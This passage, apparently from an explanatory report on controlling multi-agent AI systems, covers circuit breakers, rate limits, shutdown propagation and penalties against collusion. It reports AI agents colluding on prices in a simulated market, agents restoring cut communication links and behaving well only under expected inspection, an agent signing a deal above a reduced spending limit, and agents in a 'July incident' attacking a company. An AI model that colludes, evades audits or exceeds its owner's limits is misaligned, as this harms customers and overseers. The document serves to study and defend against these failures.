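Now suppose the mill sends damp flour and the haulier then leaves it in the rain, and either mistake alone would have ruined the flour. Zhang and colleagues' definition assumes that later steps go right, so correcting the mill's mistake saves the flour, and the mill gets the blame. Jin and colleagues instead imagine running the later steps again. If the haulier's agent leaves the flour in the rain again, neither mistake is decisive. *DCFA* (2026) assigns blame for a joint failure to the mistake whose correction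 would reduce the harm most, but here correcting either one alone would not reduce the harm. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues for reporting every plausible explanation, with reasons, instead of a single answer.

Some collective failures don't involve a mistake. When two mills' programs keep the price at 14, each is responding sensibly to the other, and the cause is the combination of their strategies. A failure is also harder to attribute when the mill, the haulier and the bakery each hold only their own agent's log.

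### Stopping the damage

Stock markets have had to stop fast-moving programs without knowing which one was at fault. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell to about 9% below the previous day's close, then regained most of the sudden drop within about twenty minutes. The two US regulators that investigated found that an investment firm had started a program to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of these contracts and traded them back and forth with each other, which raised the volume further. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

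An automatic rule at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. A rule that halts activity when some measure crosses a limit is called a *circuit breaker*. It can act within seconds because it doesn't depend on attribution.

A badly designed circuit breaker can make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced one that paused share trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and ended trading for the day if it fell 7%. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and the authorities then suspended it. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them.

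Even a well-designed stop is costly if most alarms are false. In an example from the previous section, a monitor raised 45 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Suppose stopping a colluding group prevents a loss of 1,000, while stopping an honest group costs it 100. Stopping every flagged group would save 45,000 and cost 99,900. A milder measure that prevented half the loss and cost an honest group 10 would save 22,500 and cost 9,990. The firms could apply it automatically and keep full stops for cases a person has checked.

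A *rate limit* is one such measure. In the textbook example, the price roughly tripled every five rounds. Tripling takes five seconds if the programs react every second, but five hours if they are allowed to change prices only once an hour. The limit has to apply to each owner, not each agent.

*Desynchronisation* prevents agents from all reacting at once. Suppose 60 buyers' agents are queuing at one mill and 40 at another. If all 60 notice the shorter queue and switch, the second mill has 100 buyers, who then all switch to the first. If each agent instead waits for one of six time slots, chosen at random, about 10 switch in the first slot. The queues are then about equal, so the rest have no reason to move. Schmidt Sciences lists circuit breakers, desynchronisation and rate limits among the methods it wants researchers to develop for networks of agents.

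If investigators know which agents are involved, they can isolate them. But stopping a supervising agent may leave its helpers running unseen. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that a shutdown order pass automatically to every helper, and that helpers expire after a set time in case the order never arrives. Withdrawing an agent's permissions can also fail if the agent doesn't recheck them. In an example from the report, a buyer cuts its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it signs a deal above the new limit. It should have checked again before signing, and a cooling-off period would have let the buyer cancel.

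Cutting links between agents can stop an error from spreading, but it can also stop a correction. Agents may restore the links themselves, as OpenAI's agents did two days after losing their earlier message board.

### Changing what pays

A pause doesn't change the agents' incentives. The two mills each earn 150 a week more at a price of 14 than at 11, so they will probably go back to 14 when trading resumes. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, deterring them requires that the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size be at least the gain from colluding. If the authorities have a 10% chance of catching the mills each week, the fine must be at least 1,500. But if they also wrongly fine an honest mill in 1% of weeks, that mill loses an average of 15 a week out of a profit of 50. The authorities therefore have good reason to start with a warning and increase the penalty only if the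 evidence of collusion continues.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested graded penalties in a simulated market. Two language-model firms each decided how much of two goods to produce, and could raise their profits by taking one good each. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions:

| | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 44% |
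| Published rules with graded penalties | 6% |

In the third condition, software looked for signs that the firms were dividing the market. It issued a warning first, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms could earn credits towards smaller fines by competing again. The written ban had little effect overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it.

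These results are strong evidence that enforcement changes behaviour more than a ban does, but weaker evidence that customers gained. The software penalised two of the patterns the researchers used to measure collusion, so the firms may partly have learned to avoid those patterns. Total profits fell by only 16%, and some of that drop was probably due to fines. Each market also had just two firms, and the models are no longer current.

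#### Rewards for reporting

Competition authorities also offer *leniency* to the first member of a cartel to report it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* gives the example of European truck makers. MAN revealed their cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the others had to pay €2.93 billion.

Immunity alone may not be enough to get a mill to report. Suppose each mill gains 150 from a week of collusion but has a 10% chance of a 1,000 fine, for an expected gain of 50. A mill that reports before trading starts pays no fine but gives up the 50, so it should try to report first if it expects the other mill to report, and otherwise stay silent. A reward of more than 50 makes reporting better in both cases, but the reward has to be larger if the mills expect to collude for many weeks.

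But large rewards could lead agents to take turns colluding and reporting, or to file false reports about competitors. An agent that has learned to charge high prices by trial and error may not represent this as collusion, and so may not report it. Agents also need somewhere to report, which some agents in the July incident thought they lacked.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* credits Banerjee (2023) with a proposal that does not rely on confessions. The authorities guarantee the income of the first seller to cut its price, but pay only if rivals retaliate by cutting theirs. In theory, every seller then hurries to be first, prices fall at once, and the authorities never have to pay.

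#### Audits and information

Auditors can replay an episode without the agents' private channel to see whether the coordination continues. If it does, the channel probably wasn't the cause. Choosing some audits at random makes it harder for agents to behave well only when they expect an inspection.

Limiting what agents can see may prevent collusion from starting. Suppose each mill learns the other's price four weeks late, and its own orders vary too much for it to notice that the other has undercut it. A mill that cheats now earns 300 a week for four weeks before the price war begins, instead of for one. Keeping to 14 is then worthwhile only if the weekly probability that trading continues, *c*, satisfies

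200 ≥ 300(1 − *c*⁴) + 50*c*⁴,

so *c* must be at least 0.80, compared with 0.4 before. But the same delay would also make it harder for the bakery and the hotel to share delivery slots, raising their threshold from 0.5 to 0.84. A marketplace should therefore hide the information that rivals use to police a cartel, while letting trading partners see whether the other side kept its word.

Mixing different models is a less certain remedy. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* cites evidence from Keppo and colleagues that it reduces collusion, but in the market studied by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

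### Who may act

If all the agents belonged to the hotel, its manager could read every log, stop any agent and rewrite the rules. The bakery can't do this to the mill's agent. It can withdraw its own, but in a cascade or a price war the other agents will continue without it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore distinguishes between systems with one operator, systems whose members accept shared rules, and open networks with no common authority.

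The flash crash exposed the same problem. The New York Stock Exchange had its own rule for slowing trading in a falling share, but other exchanges kept trading the same shares. The following month, regulators approved pauses that would apply to a share on all US exchanges at once.

The platform on which the agents trade could intervene fastest, because it can see all the bids, hold deposits and pause trading within seconds. But its interests may differ from its customers'. If it takes 5% of sales and the mills sell 100 sacks a week, it earns 70 a week when they charge 14 a sack and 55 when they charge 11. It also has no power over agents that move to another platform.

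A shared registry could carry an agent's penalties from one platform to the next. *Risks and Controls* describes an early version, MIT's Project NANDA, which is building a network of registries with scores for accuracy, timeliness and past incidents. If these scores come from agents' reports about one another, a group of agents can inflate its own scores or ruin a rival's, and it may not be clear who has to correct the false scores. A registry also can't stop an agent unless platforms agree to act on the records.

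Regulators can demand logs, fine owners and order every platform in a country to pause. They have the strongest claim to act for outsiders, such as the mills' customers. But their powers usually end at the border, and they are slow. California, for example, sued OpenAI about four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

Agents could instead police one another by refusing to deal with cheats or by reporting them for a reward. This is fast and works even on an open network, where an owner's only other protection may be to restrict what its own agent can do. But agents enforce whatever rules suit them. Two mills, for example, can police a third by punishing it for cutting its price, at their customers' expense. In the July incident, agents obeyed one another's vetoes while they attacked another company.

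The most practical arrangement is probably to let the platform impose short pauses automatically and require an independent body to approve longer ones, with a regulator able to overrule both. The firms would have to accept this arrangement and agree on who pays for a false stop before they connect their agents. A platform that always pays may hesitate to stop a real cascade, while one that never pays has little reason to avoid false alarms.
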